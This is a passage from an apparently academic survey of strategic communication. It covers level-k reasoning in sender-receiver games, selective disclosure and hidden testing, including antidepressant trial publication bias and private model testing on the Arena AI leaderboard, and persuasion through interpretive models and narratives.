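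Cai and Wang measured levels in a session where 32 students played 31 rounds with a gap of 4, switching between sender and receiver. Level-0 senders report the true number, level-1 senders add 4 (up to the maximum of 9), and level-2 senders always report 9. Level-0 receivers believe the message, level-1 receivers undo the level-1 exaggeration, and level-2 receivers always choose 5. Cai and Wang assigned a student to a level when at least about 60% of the student's choices matched it. One student told the truth in 91% of rounds as a sender and believed the message in 95% of rounds as a receiver.

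Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, ran a similar game at Caltech with the numbers 1 to 5 and gaps of 0, 1 or 2. They also found overcommunication, with correlations of around 0.3 at the largest gap, where theory predicts zero. The table compares the levels in the two experiments.

| Type | Cai and Wang, senders | Cai and Wang, receivers | Wang and colleagues, senders |
|---|---|---|---|
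| Level 0 | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Level 1 | 25% | 9% | 25% |
| Level 2 | 31% | 34% | 25% |
| Sophisticated | 13% | 28% | 14% |
| Equilibrium | cannot be identified | same as level 2 | 18% |
| Unclassified | 25% | 19% | none |

Literal-minded players are a minority in both experiments, and most senders exaggerate by one or two steps. The boundaries between the types are less certain. In Cai and Wang's game, level-2 and sophisticated senders behave differently only when the number is 1. The model reproduces the overall results only if the unclassified students choose at random half the time. If they instead divide their time between levels 0 and 1, the model predicts a correlation of 0.53 between numbers and messages, but the actual figure in that session was 0.38. Cai and Wang also tried quantal response equilibrium, in which people predict others correctly but make errors, with costly errors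 less common. It predicted a correlation of 0.33, about as good a fit as the level-k model with random choices.

Senders' choices alone couldn't settle how they were thinking, so Wang and colleagues also tracked their eyes. A level-1 sender should look at two payoffs, one for an action equal to the true number and one for an action equal to the number plus the gap. A level-2 sender should look one step further. Choices had placed six of the tracked senders at level 1 or 2, and the eye movements of five of them fitted that level better than any other. But the experimenters did not show these senders the gap on screen, and senders had to compare the first two payoffs to work it out. Looking at those payoffs is therefore weak evidence of level-1 reasoning, while looking one step further is stronger evidence of level-2 reasoning.

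Senders also looked at the payoffs for the true number about five times as long as at those for each other number. The receiver doesn't know the true number, so a sender taking the receiver's point of view would have looked at the payoffs more evenly. Senders' pupils widened more when their messages were further from the truth, which could reflect mental effort or guilt. Guilt alone does not explain the results well, because senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs lied more. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, also found that most truthful messages were the best choice given what the sender believed, so honesty for its own sake explains few of them.

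### Do people have a stable level?

If a level describes how far ahead a person can think, it should carry over from one game to another. Hsieh and Wang tested this with 118 students in Taiwan, who played the game first with five numbers and then with three, which is simpler. The share of level-1 senders fell from 39% to 25%, more senders reached level 2, and the share at level 0 stayed at 12–14%. Hsieh and Wang suggest that senders in the more complicated game expect their opponents to think less far ahead. But practice could also explain the change, because the simpler game always came second. Level-2 reasoning also leads to the equilibrium strategy in the three-number game, so the level-2 group there includes senders who would reach a higher level in other games.

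Experience should help in a level-k model, because people err by holding wrong beliefs about what others do, and feedback can correct those beliefs. Cai and Wang found no clear learning over 31 rounds, even among the believers, who had the most to gain. The students in their experiment saw only the results of their own games. Receivers did become less gullible in an earlier experiment by Blume and colleagues, which lasted 60 rounds and showed players what other pairs had done.

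### A test with verifiable information

Cheap-talk results may not carry over to disclosure, where the receiver can trust every statement and has to be suspicious only of silence. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, tested level-k reasoning in a disclosure game. Participants in groups of six played workers with productivities of 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200. Workers who revealed their productivity earned that amount minus a cost, and those who concealed it earned the average productivity of everyone who concealed. In equilibrium, everyone except the least productive worker discloses.

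The cost of disclosing changes how many steps of reasoning workers need before they disclose. Suppose level-0 workers conceal. A level-1 worker then expects to earn 483 by concealing, the average productivity of all six workers. If disclosing costs 100, only the top worker gains from it at level 1, earning 507. The second worker would earn 482 and discloses only after working out that the top worker will, and the fifth worker needs five steps. If disclosing costs 28, the top three workers disclose at level 1 and the next two at level 2.

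In half of the sessions, participants had five minutes in which they could see the others' current choices and the resulting payoffs and change their own decision at any time, so they did not have to predict anything. Benndorf and colleagues predicted disclosure using the levels they measured in a 2017 experiment, in which 18% of participants were at level 0 and 45% reached at least level 3. The predictions are ranges because level-0 workers might disclose with any probability. The table covers the five workers who should disclose.

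| Cost | Others' choices | Predicted disclosure | Actual disclosure | Groups in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | hidden | 39–54% | 55% | 0% |
| 100 | visible | 58–85% | 67% | 42% |
| 28 | hidden | 76–92% | 78% | 30% |
| 28 | visible | 80–96% | 95% | 73% |

The model predicts the averages well, although the ranges are wide, but it is less accurate for individual workers. With the high cost and hidden choices, the second worker disclosed more often than the first (91% against 73%), and the fifth never disclosed, although the model predicted 7–21%. Only 11 groups played this version. The lower cost clearly increased disclosure. There is weaker evidence that visible choices also did, and their effect was not significant at the high cost. The experiment provides no evidence about how receivers behave, because a formula set the wages using the correct interpretation of silence. The results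 show that even when receivers are fully skeptical, senders may fail to disclose because they don't think far enough ahead to see that disclosing would earn them more.

### Levels or cursedness?

Level-k and cursedness both predict that receivers will think too well of silent senders, but for different reasons. A level-k receiver is wrong about which senders stay silent but reasons correctly from that belief, while a cursed receiver makes a mistake in the inference itself. In Fong and colleagues' version of cursedness, the receiver's belief in any possibility never falls below χ times its original probability (Lin and Tan 2025, *Cursed Job Market Signaling*). With χ = 1/2, a receiver in the five-number game still thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a 5 after silence, while a level-1 receiver rules out a 5.

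This difference shows up in individual guesses. If senders hide 1 and 2, level-k receivers should guess 3, 1.5 or 1, while cursed receivers could guess anything from 1.5 to 3 if χ varies between people. Guesses of 1 are the stronger evidence for level-k, because a cursed receiver never guesses below the correct value. Clusters at 3 and 1.5 alone would not tell the models apart, since a mixture of naive and fully rational receivers also produces them. A longer scale makes the test better, because with ten numbers level-k predicts a separate cluster for each of four levels. Cognitive hierarchy is harder to distinguish from cursedness, because its receivers also assign some probability to a 5.

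Experimenters could also replace the sender with a computer and announce that it hides 1 and 2. Receivers would then have no reason to misjudge the sender's behavior, so anyone above level 0 should guess 1.5, while a cursed receiver with χ = 1/2 would still guess 2.25. Another test would be to ask senders what guess they expect after silence. In cursed equilibrium, senders predict the guess correctly on average, whereas level-1 senders expect a 3 even when most receivers guess lower.

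## Running many tests and reporting the favorable ones

Most of the senders so far had a single fact to show or hide. A drug company with a dozen trials can choose which ones to report. In Milgrom's equilibrium for a salesman who holds N items and can show up to K, the buyer assumes that the hidden items are no better than the weakest one shown. If the salesman shows fewer than K, the buyer assumes that all the hidden items are as bad as possible.

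With such a buyer, the salesman always gains by swapping a shown item for a better one. The better item counts for more, and if it replaces the weakest one on display, it also raises the highest value the buyer will assign to the hidden items. The salesman therefore shows his K best items, which makes the buyer's assumption correct. Farina and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium in which receivers always respond more favorably to more favorable messages.

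### What the best of ten is worth

In an example from Farina and colleagues, the state is good or bad with equal probability, and each signal is A, B, C or D. In the good state their probabilities are 45%, 25%, 20% and 10%, and in the bad state they are 10%, 20%, 25% and 45%. The sender sees N signals and may show one.

A receiver who sees an A drawn at random should believe the state is good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. If the sender picks the best of N signals, an A means only that at least one of them was an A, which has probability 1 − 0.55ᴺ in the good state and 1 − 0.9ᴺ in the bad state. With ten signals these probabilities are 0.997 and 0.651, so the receiver should believe the state is good with probability 0.997 / (0.997 + 0.651), or 0.60.

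| Signals the sender holds | Chance of having an A in the bad state | Correct belief after an A | Correct belief after a B | Naive receiver's average guess | Correlation between a skeptical receiver's guess and the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

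A naive receiver who sees an A puts the probability that the state is good at 0.82, however many signals the sender searched through. The state is good half the time, so guesses should average 0.50, but a naive receiver's guesses average 0.77 when the sender has ten signals. A skeptical receiver's guesses always average 0.50, so extra signals don't help the sender on average. Laboratory receivers fall in between. They become more skeptical as the number of signals rises, but not skeptical enough.

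Some selection helps a skeptical receiver, who learns more from the best of four signals than from one random signal (a correlation of 0.59 instead of 0.48). As N grows, senders in the bad state find an A more often, so an A is weaker evidence of the good state. But a sender who shows a B reveals that none of the N signals was an A, which rarely happens in the good state. A random B is mildly good news, while a B that is the best of ten nearly proves that the state is bad. Farina and colleagues credit Fishman and Hagerty (1990) with showing that informativeness need not fall steadily as N grows when the sender discloses one signal with two possible values. With a fixed K and a finite list of possible signals, informativeness always falls to zero eventually, because with enough signals every sender has K As to show.

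Raising K, the number of signals the sender can show, also changes what the receiver learns. Suppose the sender holds ten signals and can show three. If it shows three As, the receiver should put the probability of the good state at 0.93, since a sender in the bad state has at least three As only 7% of the time. If it shows an A and two Bs, the probability should be just 0.08, because the sender would have shown a second A if it had one. If the same sender could show only one signal, it would show the A, and the correct probability would be 0.60. A naive receiver treats the A and two Bs as three random draws and puts the probability at 0.88.

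The long-run loss of information depends on there being a best possible signal that everyone can eventually show. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017 working version; published 2021) instead treats each result as the true effect plus random noise. An evaluator sees either one random result or the highest of several, knows which it is, and accepts or rejects a treatment. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest result is always more useful than a single random one. The highest of ten results is on average 1.54 noise standard deviations above the true effect, but its own standard deviation is only 0.59 times that of a single result. An evaluator who subtracts the 1.54 standard deviations therefore gets a more precise estimate than a single random result would give, while one who does not make this correction is far too optimistic.

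The effect of selection on the evaluator depends on the kind of noise. Exponential noise produces more extreme highs, so the best of ten results varies more than a single result does, and selection always hurts the evaluator. With uniform noise, selection helps evaluators who mainly fear accepting a bad treatment and harms those who mainly fear rejecting a good one. Di Tillio and colleagues also find that evaluators tend to do worse when they are unsure how many results the researcher chose from.

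### When the receiver does not know how many tests there were

Suppose half of all senders hold one signal, half hold 50, and the receiver cannot tell them apart. The correct belief after an A is then 0.57. A sender who drew one signal and got an A has evidence worth 0.82 but gets 0.57, because the A might have come from a sender who searched through 50 signals, who gets 0.57 instead of 0.50. Senders with one signal lose for the same reason as the uninformed senders in Dye's model, who cannot prove that they have nothing to hide.

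*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) studies this problem for large data sets. The receiver sees how many observations the sender submits but not how many the sender had. Suppose a good drug helps 60% of patients and a poor one helps 40%. A company that tested a poor drug on 1,000 people has 400 successes. If it drops 333 of the failures, it can submit results for 667 patients with a 60% success rate, the same as a complete trial of a good drug on 667 people would show.

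Dropping failures shrinks the reported data set, and the receiver can see its size. If no company can have tested a drug on more than 1,000 patients, a reported set of 700 with a 60% success rate would need 420 successes, more than a poor drug would produce. Large samples are therefore convincing partly because it is hard to drop many failures and still have a large sample left. In Gao's equilibrium, companies with a lot of data on poor products gain, while companies with good products and little data lose even though they disclose everything. These distortions disappear as the receiver becomes certain how much data the sender has.

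Evidence can also pass through several people, each of whom may leave some of it out. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models a chain in which each person makes one observation, may inherit others, and chooses which to pass on. Everyone wants the next person to be as optimistic as possible, like parents who tell their children stories about hard work paying off. When messages rarely get lost, people pass on only the most favorable kind of observation, because each extra observation they share implies that someone left out another stretch of discouraging results. These stretches get longer as messages get lost less often.

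### Testing until something succeeds

Senders often decide how many tests to run, and outsiders may never see the failures. Researchers commonly call a result significant if a useless product would produce it at most 5% of the time. If a company runs 20 independent tests of a useless product, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one significant result.

Suppose half of all products work, and a working product passes a test 80% of the time, while one that doesn't work passes 5% of the time. If a company runs one test and the product passes, the probability that the product works is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or 0.94. If the company always runs 20 independent tests and reports one success whenever it has any, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.64), or 0.61, because a working product is almost certain to pass at least one test and a product that doesn't work has a 64% chance of doing so.

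In Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), the sender privately runs a series of experiments, each with two possible outcomes, and chooses which results to disclose. Henry (2009) and Herresthal's *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2022) also study senders who can hide test results.

Demanding more successes can deter a company from testing a useless product until it gets favorable results, but only if tests are expensive enough. Suppose approval is worth $1,000 to a company, each test costs $10, and the company knows whether its product works. A useless product needs 20 tests on average to produce one success, which costs $200, so if one success is enough for approval, testing until one appears is profitable. If the receiver demands six successes, the average cost rises to $1,200 and the company gives up. A company with a working product needs only 7.5 tests on average to produce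 six successes, which cost $75. It has to pay for most of those tests only because the receiver cannot see how many failed, and this is the expense referred to in the subtitle of Henry's article, "The Cost of Proving Your Honesty". The defense weakens as tests get cheaper, and rerunning an analysis on a computer costs almost nothing.

Researchers can also select favorable evidence before the official test begins. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) gives an example with two sites, where a treatment has an independent 50% chance of working at each. A researcher secretly learns whether it works at one site, then runs the trial there if it does and at the other site if it doesn't. After a success, a naive evaluator still assumes a 50% chance that the treatment works at the untested site, and so expects an average effect of 3/4. The correct figure is 2/3, because after a success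 the treatment is equally likely to work at both sites, only the first, or only the second.

Being able to peek can hurt the researcher. If an evaluator approves only when the expected effect is at least 0.7, a success in an honest trial is enough for approval. But if the evaluator knows that the researcher can peek, no trial result is enough, so the researcher would gain from being able to rule out peeking.

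Even a very large sample can give the wrong answer if someone chose where to collect it. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) describes Allcott's analysis of 111 trials of an American energy-saving program, which together covered more than 8 million people. The sponsor tended to start at sites where the program had a large effect, and the effect declined at later sites.

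Selection helps a sender most when the receiver doesn't correct for it at all. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, model a receiver who averages the observations they see with a fixed starting value. In their example, one observation in five is a 9 and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. A receiver who sees many 9s and no 4s ends up close to 9. An observation raises the receiver's average only if it is above that average, so a sender who wants a high estimate gains by leaving out the rest. Cao and Sun note that receivers in experiments do correct for selection, but too little.

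### Registering tests in advance

When researchers list each test in a public registry before running it, receivers can find out N, the number of tests. If the registry lists 20 tests and the company reports one success, a skeptical reader assumes that the other 19 failed. A product that passes 80% of its tests would almost never fail 19 of 20. Registration lets receivers see that the company is withholding results, which again gives it a reason to disclose them.

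This works only if researchers report what they registered and readers check the registry. A reader who sees only the one success still believes 0.94. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a review of 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to submit results to American regulators. Only 40.9% of the trials met the one-year deadline. The paper also mentions Merck, which delayed releasing trial data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems after the drug had gone on sale.

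Dai and colleagues focus mainly on tests outside the registry. In their model, a sender publicly commits to one experiment and can then run others in private and disclose any of the results. The receiver takes action 0 if the chance of the good state is below 1/3, action 2 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and action 3 if it is above 2/3. The sender wants the highest action. Suppose the public experiment leaves the chance at 1/2. A receiver with what Dai and colleagues call the naive belief, that nothing is hidden, chooses action 2. But the sender can then privately run an experiment that reveals the state, disclose a good result to get action 3, and hide a bad one to still get action 2.

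A receiver who expects this will treat silence after the public experiment as bad news, so the sender's middling result loses some of its value even if it is honest. A public result that raises the chance to 3/4 keeps its value, because the sender already gets the highest action and gains nothing from further tests.

The damage arises only if the receiver is unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run. If everyone knows the limit is three, the sender can run three meaningless experiments and publish them all to prove that nothing is hidden. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies a similar game with a less demanding definition of equilibrium and finds conditions under which the sender can do as well as if hidden tests were impossible.

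Registration also doesn't make anyone investigate a question whose answer might be unfavorable. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studies a sender who investigates in secret and can misreport the findings only within limits. If the sender can prove findings more favorable than the receiver's starting belief, the receiver learns everything the sender found. The sender can then influence the receiver only by choosing what not to find out.

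### Antidepressant trials

Drug regulators hold records of trials that never reach medical journals, so researchers can compare those records with what the journals publish. In 2008, Turner and colleagues did this for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished, while journals published 11 in a form that suggested a positive result and three as negative or inconclusive.

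A doctor reading the journals would have found that 94% of published trials were positive, while the FDA judged 51% of all trials positive. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so publication inflated it by about a third. The drugs still beat placebo on average in the full data. The comparison shows how skewed the available evidence was, but not how much doctors discounted it.

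In 2022, Turner and new colleagues repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants with 30 trials, half of which the FDA had judged positive. Journals reported seven of the other 15 as not positive, a much higher share than in the earlier study. The gap between published and full results had roughly halved, to 0.05 standard deviations. Rules on registering trials and reporting their results had tightened in the meantime. The improvement is consistent with the case for registration, but a comparison of older and newer drugs can't separate the effect of the rules from other changes.

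### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores for a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million of these comparisons and found that some companies tested several versions of a model under anonymous labels before choosing one to release. Google tested ten versions between January and March 2025, and Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release that year. Meta then published one model, which ranked second, according to the paper's conference abstract.

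Choosing the top scorer raises a company's score partly because versions differ in quality, and testing helps the company find a good one. Scores also depend partly on luck, and the top scorer has probably had more than its share. Singh and colleagues simulated the combined effect, but their estimates are inconsistent. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from 20. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model to the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

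Arena replied that the simulation's results depended on an arbitrary choice of how much scores vary, and that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that helping companies find their best version is part of a benchmark's purpose.

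The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about ±21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if these are 95% margins. The highest-scoring of 27 such copies would then score about two standard deviations, or some 21 points, too high on average. That is closer to Arena's estimate than to 100 points, but enough to move a model past several competitors.

The defense that testing finds the best version works only if the public gets that version. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Anyone who took the entry's score as evidence about the standard Llama 4 model was misled, even if luck played no part in it.

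Arena has since revised its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as of April 30, 2026, every company may still test several versions of a model anonymously, and Arena shares the results only with that company. A company that wants a score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena marks pre-release scores as preliminary until it has enough new votes.

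New votes correct for luck no matter how many versions a company tried, as a repeat trial would for a drug. In the example of the company that ran 20 tests, a receiver could ignore the reported success and start from even odds. If the product then passed one new test whose result would become public either way, the receiver could justifiably put the probability that it works at 0.94. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including publication of every score and a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. The rules require neither, so readers of the ranking cannot tell whether a model was its company's only attempt or the best of 27.

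## Persuading by supplying the interpretation

A company that truthfully publishes every test it ran can no longer mislead people by concealing or selecting results, but it can still mislead them through its explanation of what the results mean. Explanations are harder to check than facts. For example, it is easy to check a diamond's weight but hard to tell whether a run of good years came from skill or luck.

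### Borrowed associations

Alberto Culver advertised a shampoo with the slogan "We put silk in the bottle." The bottle did contain some silk, but the company's spokesman conceded during the campaign that silk "doesn't really do anything for hair." Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2008), in *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion*, use the case to explain how a true but irrelevant statement can persuade. People sort situations into categories and reason the same way about everything in a category. Silkiness is a good quality in hair, so shoppers who group shampoo with hair treat silk as a good quality in shampoo, an effect the economists call transference.

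In their model, a coarse thinker's estimate is the average of the estimates a careful person would reach in each situation in the category, weighted by how common each situation is. If a careful person rates hair 4 points higher when told it is silky, but doesn't rate a shampoo any higher for containing silk, and judging hair makes up a quarter of the category, then the slogan raises the coarse thinker's rating of the shampoo by 1 point. Coarse thinkers can also react too little, since a fact that should add 4 points to the shampoo but has no bearing on hair adds only 3. The categories resemble Jehiel's analogy classes, except that the error is about what a fact means, not how other people behave.

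Skeptical inference does not help here. A receiver who works out exactly why the company mentions silk ends up with the same estimate as one who takes the slogan at face value. The decision to mention silk reveals nothing about the shampoo, so there is nothing to correct for, and the extra point comes from what the receiver knows about hair. (In a variant with different weights the two receivers can disagree, but the slogan still works.)

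A message can also change which category people use. Avis, which rented fewer cars than Hertz, advertised for about forty years with "We are number two. We try harder." Customers already knew that Avis was smaller. Its size counted against it if they saw it as a loser but in its favor if they saw it as an underdog. In the model, people adopt whichever category seems more likely and ignore the other, so a slogan that changes which one they adopt also changes how they interpret facts they already knew.

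Mullainathan and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Carpenter, Glazer and Nakamoto in which participants preferred down jackets with "alpine class fill," even when the experimenters had told them the feature was irrelevant. One explanation is transference from skiing equipment, but participants may also have taken an unusual feature as a sign of a premium product.

### The story that fits best

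Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, let the sender propose explanations freely and ask which ones a receiver will accept. They call an explanation a model, which specifies how likely the observed data would be in each possible state of the world. A model's fit is the probability it assigns to the data, averaged over the receiver's prior beliefs about the state. The receiver has a default model and switches to the sender's if it fits at least as well.

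In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor starts out thinking every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the investor assumes the rate never changed, they expect the next startup to have a 4/7 (57%) chance of success. Suppose this assumption is correct. The entrepreneur argues that the rate changed after the second startup, so only the last three count. An investor who accepts this would put the chance at 4/5 (80%).

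The entrepreneur's story also fits the record better. With a constant rate, the probability of exactly this sequence is 1/60, or 1.7%. With a fresh rate after the second startup, it is 1/12, or 8.3% (1/3 for the two failures times 1/4 for the three successes). The investor therefore switches to the wrong model and is misled by 23 percentage points without hearing any false facts about the record.

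The entrepreneur selected an explanation by deciding where to put the break after seeing the record. The investor's mistake resembles that of a reader who sees one significant result and doesn't ask how many tests the company ran. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers ignore this freedom to fit the explanation to the record, and that they can judge explanations but not invent them.

The second assumption is too strong as a general description. In *Extracting Models From Data Sets* (Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024), participants who saw observations with almost no information about where the data came from identified the correct pattern of correlations 61% of the time. But finding the right model unaided may not protect people from a persuader, since the investor in the startup example began with the right model.

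### How far a story can move a belief

Stories that fit well cannot move beliefs very far. For each state *w*, let *p*(*w*) be the receiver's prior belief and *q*(*w*) the belief the sender wants to induce. Let *L*(*w*) be the probability of the data in state *w* under the sender's model, and *F* the model's fit. By Bayes' rule,

*q*(*w*) = *p*(*w*) × *L*(*w*) / *F*, so *L*(*w*) = *F* × *q*(*w*) / *p*(*w*).

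*L*(*w*) is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so *F* cannot exceed *p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*) for any state. The best possible fit is the smallest of these ratios, and the sender can reach it by setting *F* equal to that ratio and calculating each *L*(*w*) from the formula. When the receiver is willing to consider any model, the sender can induce the target belief if and only if the default model's fit is no higher than the smallest ratio.

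Suppose a sender wants to raise a receiver's belief that a fund is good from 0.2 to 0.8. The ratio of the prior belief to the target belief is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for "good" and 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for "bad." For the sender to succeed, the default model must give the data a probability no higher than the smaller ratio, 0.25. Under the best-fitting story that produces the target belief, a good fund would certainly have produced these results and a bad one would have done so 6.25% of the time. This story gives the data a probability of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.25.

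Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply the limit to an investor named Pat, who thinks 20% of actively managed funds are good and will invest in a fund if he thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. By default, he believes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones had high returns last year. A high return then has a probability of 35%, and after seeing one he puts the chance that the fund is good at 43%. If a broker tells him that only good funds have high returns, he rejects the claim because it gives high returns a probability of at most 20%, below the 35% under his default. She can raise his estimate to at most 0.2 / 0.35, or 57%, by saying that all good funds and about 19% of bad ones have high returns, and this is enough to make him invest.

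A long, noisy record gives the broker more room to persuade, because any honest account makes the exact sequence of results improbable. Suppose Pat still starts at 20% but thinks the annual results have nothing to do with the fund's quality. The table compares a record in which each result was a coin toss with one in which Pat was 95% confident of each result beforehand.

| Years in the record | Fit of default, coin-toss results | Highest belief the broker can induce | Fit of default, predictable results | Highest belief the broker can induce |
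|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 40% | 0.95 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.90 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 100% | 0.86 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 100% | 0.60 | 33% |
| 32 | almost 0 | 100% | 0.19 | 100% |

After three coin tosses, the broker can convince Pat of anything if Pat will accept a claim such as "good funds always go up, down and up again." Real people reject many such stories, so a persuader could achieve less in practice than this limit allows. In the startup example, the entrepreneur reaches 80% if the investor accepts only stories about a break in the record, and 99% if the investor accepts any story.

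More data protects receivers only if they will not accept a new interpretation of it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that enough data with a fixed meaning eventually rules out every false belief, but enough data that is open to interpretation lets the sender induce any belief that the fixed-meaning data does not rule out. For example, a presidential candidate's long record in office gives both the candidate and the opponents plenty to reinterpret, but they cannot reinterpret the fact that a 29-year-old is too young to serve.

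### Advisers who explain a company's record

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested the theory with participants who played investors and financial advisers. Both saw whether a company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, and that its chance of success was constant before the change and constant after it. Investors earned more the closer their estimate was to the success rate under the new chief executive. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, others if it was low, and others if it was accurate. Investors did not know which kind of adviser they had. The adviser sent a message stating when the change took place and the success rates before and after it, and could make up all three.

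One of their example records runs failure, success, success, failure, four successes, failure, success. The best-fitting story is that the success rate changed after year 4, from 50% to 83%. An adviser who wants a higher estimate can keep that date and claim the rate is now 90%, which makes the record only 12% less likely. The adviser could instead claim that the rate fell from 75% to 50% after year 8, and the record would still be two thirds as likely as under the best-fitting story. The same ten noisy years can therefore support estimates of the current rate that are 40 percentage points apart.

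In one treatment, investors knew their advisers had no information beyond the public record. A fully strategic investor should ignore these advisers' messages, but investors whose adviser wanted a high estimate still gave higher estimates than those whose adviser wanted a low one. Advisers biased the rate that mattered to them and adjusted the rest of the story to match the record. When the experimenters made a story fit the record less well, investors believed it less. An investor who finds ten results hard to read might reasonably rely on someone else's analysis, but that alone would not justify trusting an adviser with unknown motives.

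When investors had to choose between the true process and a story written by an adviser, they chose the adviser's story 49% of the time, no better than chance. Three measures meant to protect investors failed to bring the average investor closer to the truth. Barron and Fries (2025) registered a follow-up in which one group of investors learns the advisers' incentives in every round.

### Choosing between two models

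The adviser experiment does not separate how much people trust the sender from how they weigh competing explanations. Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, removed the sender. A computer picked bag A or bag B with equal probability and drew a ball from it. Participants saw the ball's color and estimated the chance that it came from bag A. They did not know what the bags contained, but they knew that one of two equally likely models was correct, and the experimenters told them what each model implied about the bag.

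In one pair of models, bags A and B each hold six balls, which are either purple or orange. Model 1 puts one purple ball in A and three in B, while Model 2 puts five in A and one in B. Drawing a purple ball is more likely under Model 2, and drawing an orange ball is more likely under Model 1. In both cases, the draw is evidence for bag A under the better-fitting model. People who adopt the better-fitting model therefore become more confident in bag A whichever color they see.

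| How people combine the models | Belief in bag A after purple | Belief in bag A after orange | Share of answers across all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the best-fitting model | 83% | 63% | about 33% |
| Use only the worst-fitting model | 25% | 17% | 12% |
| Average the two predictions equally | 54% | 40% | 18% |
| Weigh each model by how well it fits (Bayes' rule) | 60% | 43% | 8% |

Under Bayes' rule, the average belief after seeing the data must equal the belief before, which here is 50%. People who always use the best-fitting model have an average belief of 71% afterward. When participants in the experiment judged the same pair of models after each color, their answers moved in the same direction for both colors half of the time. A persuader can exploit this without knowing what the data will be. A politician can spread both the view that vote counts are reliable and the view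 that elections are rigged, and supporters can adopt whichever one fits the result.

Choosing the best-fitting model remained the most common rule when the experimenters withheld the odds of each model and when they added a third model that gave the correct Bayesian answer. More than 40% of participants followed the same rule in all seven tasks. Evidence from other designs is more mixed. Aina and Schneider report that Musolff and Zimmermann (2025) found people more likely to rely on a single model when the calculations were harder, while Kendall and Charles (2025) found that people shown several causal stories tended to average them.

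### Stories told after the fact

Receivers could protect themselves by asking whether the sender would have told a different story if the data had been different. After high returns, the broker's story raises Pat's belief that the fund is good to 57%. After low returns, which Pat expects 65% of the time, she can say that all good funds and 56% of bad ones have low returns. That raises his belief to 0.2 / 0.65, or 31%, when the correct figure is 8%. Over many funds his belief would average 40%, twice what it should be. The two stories contradict each other, since good funds cannot all have high returns and all have low ones, but Pat hears only the story that fits the result.

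*The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) studies a receiver who hears the interpretation before the news arrives and accepts it only if it leaves the overall frequency of each kind of news unchanged. If the broker had to commit to one such story in advance, she could still raise Pat's belief to 57% after high returns, but the same story would imply that a fund with low returns is certainly bad. Pat's belief would average the correct 20% across high and low returns, but he would still invest in funds that he should turn down. In an earlier version of the paper, Ispano finds that this requirement can even harm the receiver.

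Pat could also demand a better fit from people who earn commissions. If he accepted the broker's story only when it fit at least a third better than his own, no story could move him above the 43% he would reach on his own. But this rule would also make him reject good advice whenever his own model was wrong. Schwartzstein and Sunderam warn that such skepticism makes people respond less to all data.

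Holding senders to their earlier statements helps less than one might expect, because a sender who plans ahead can keep calling the record inconclusive until the day of the decision, and only then interpret it.

New data is a fairer test of an interpretation. Jim Collins's 2001 book *Good to Great* picked 11 companies whose shares had far outperformed the market for 15 years and looked for what they had in common. At the time, a model in which the companies' prospects had improved at the start of those 15 years fit the returns eight times better than a model in which nothing had changed. After nearly 20 more years of slightly below-average returns, the improvement model was 25% less likely than the no-change model. The book was still among the five bestselling business books of 2016–17.

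### Rival interpreters

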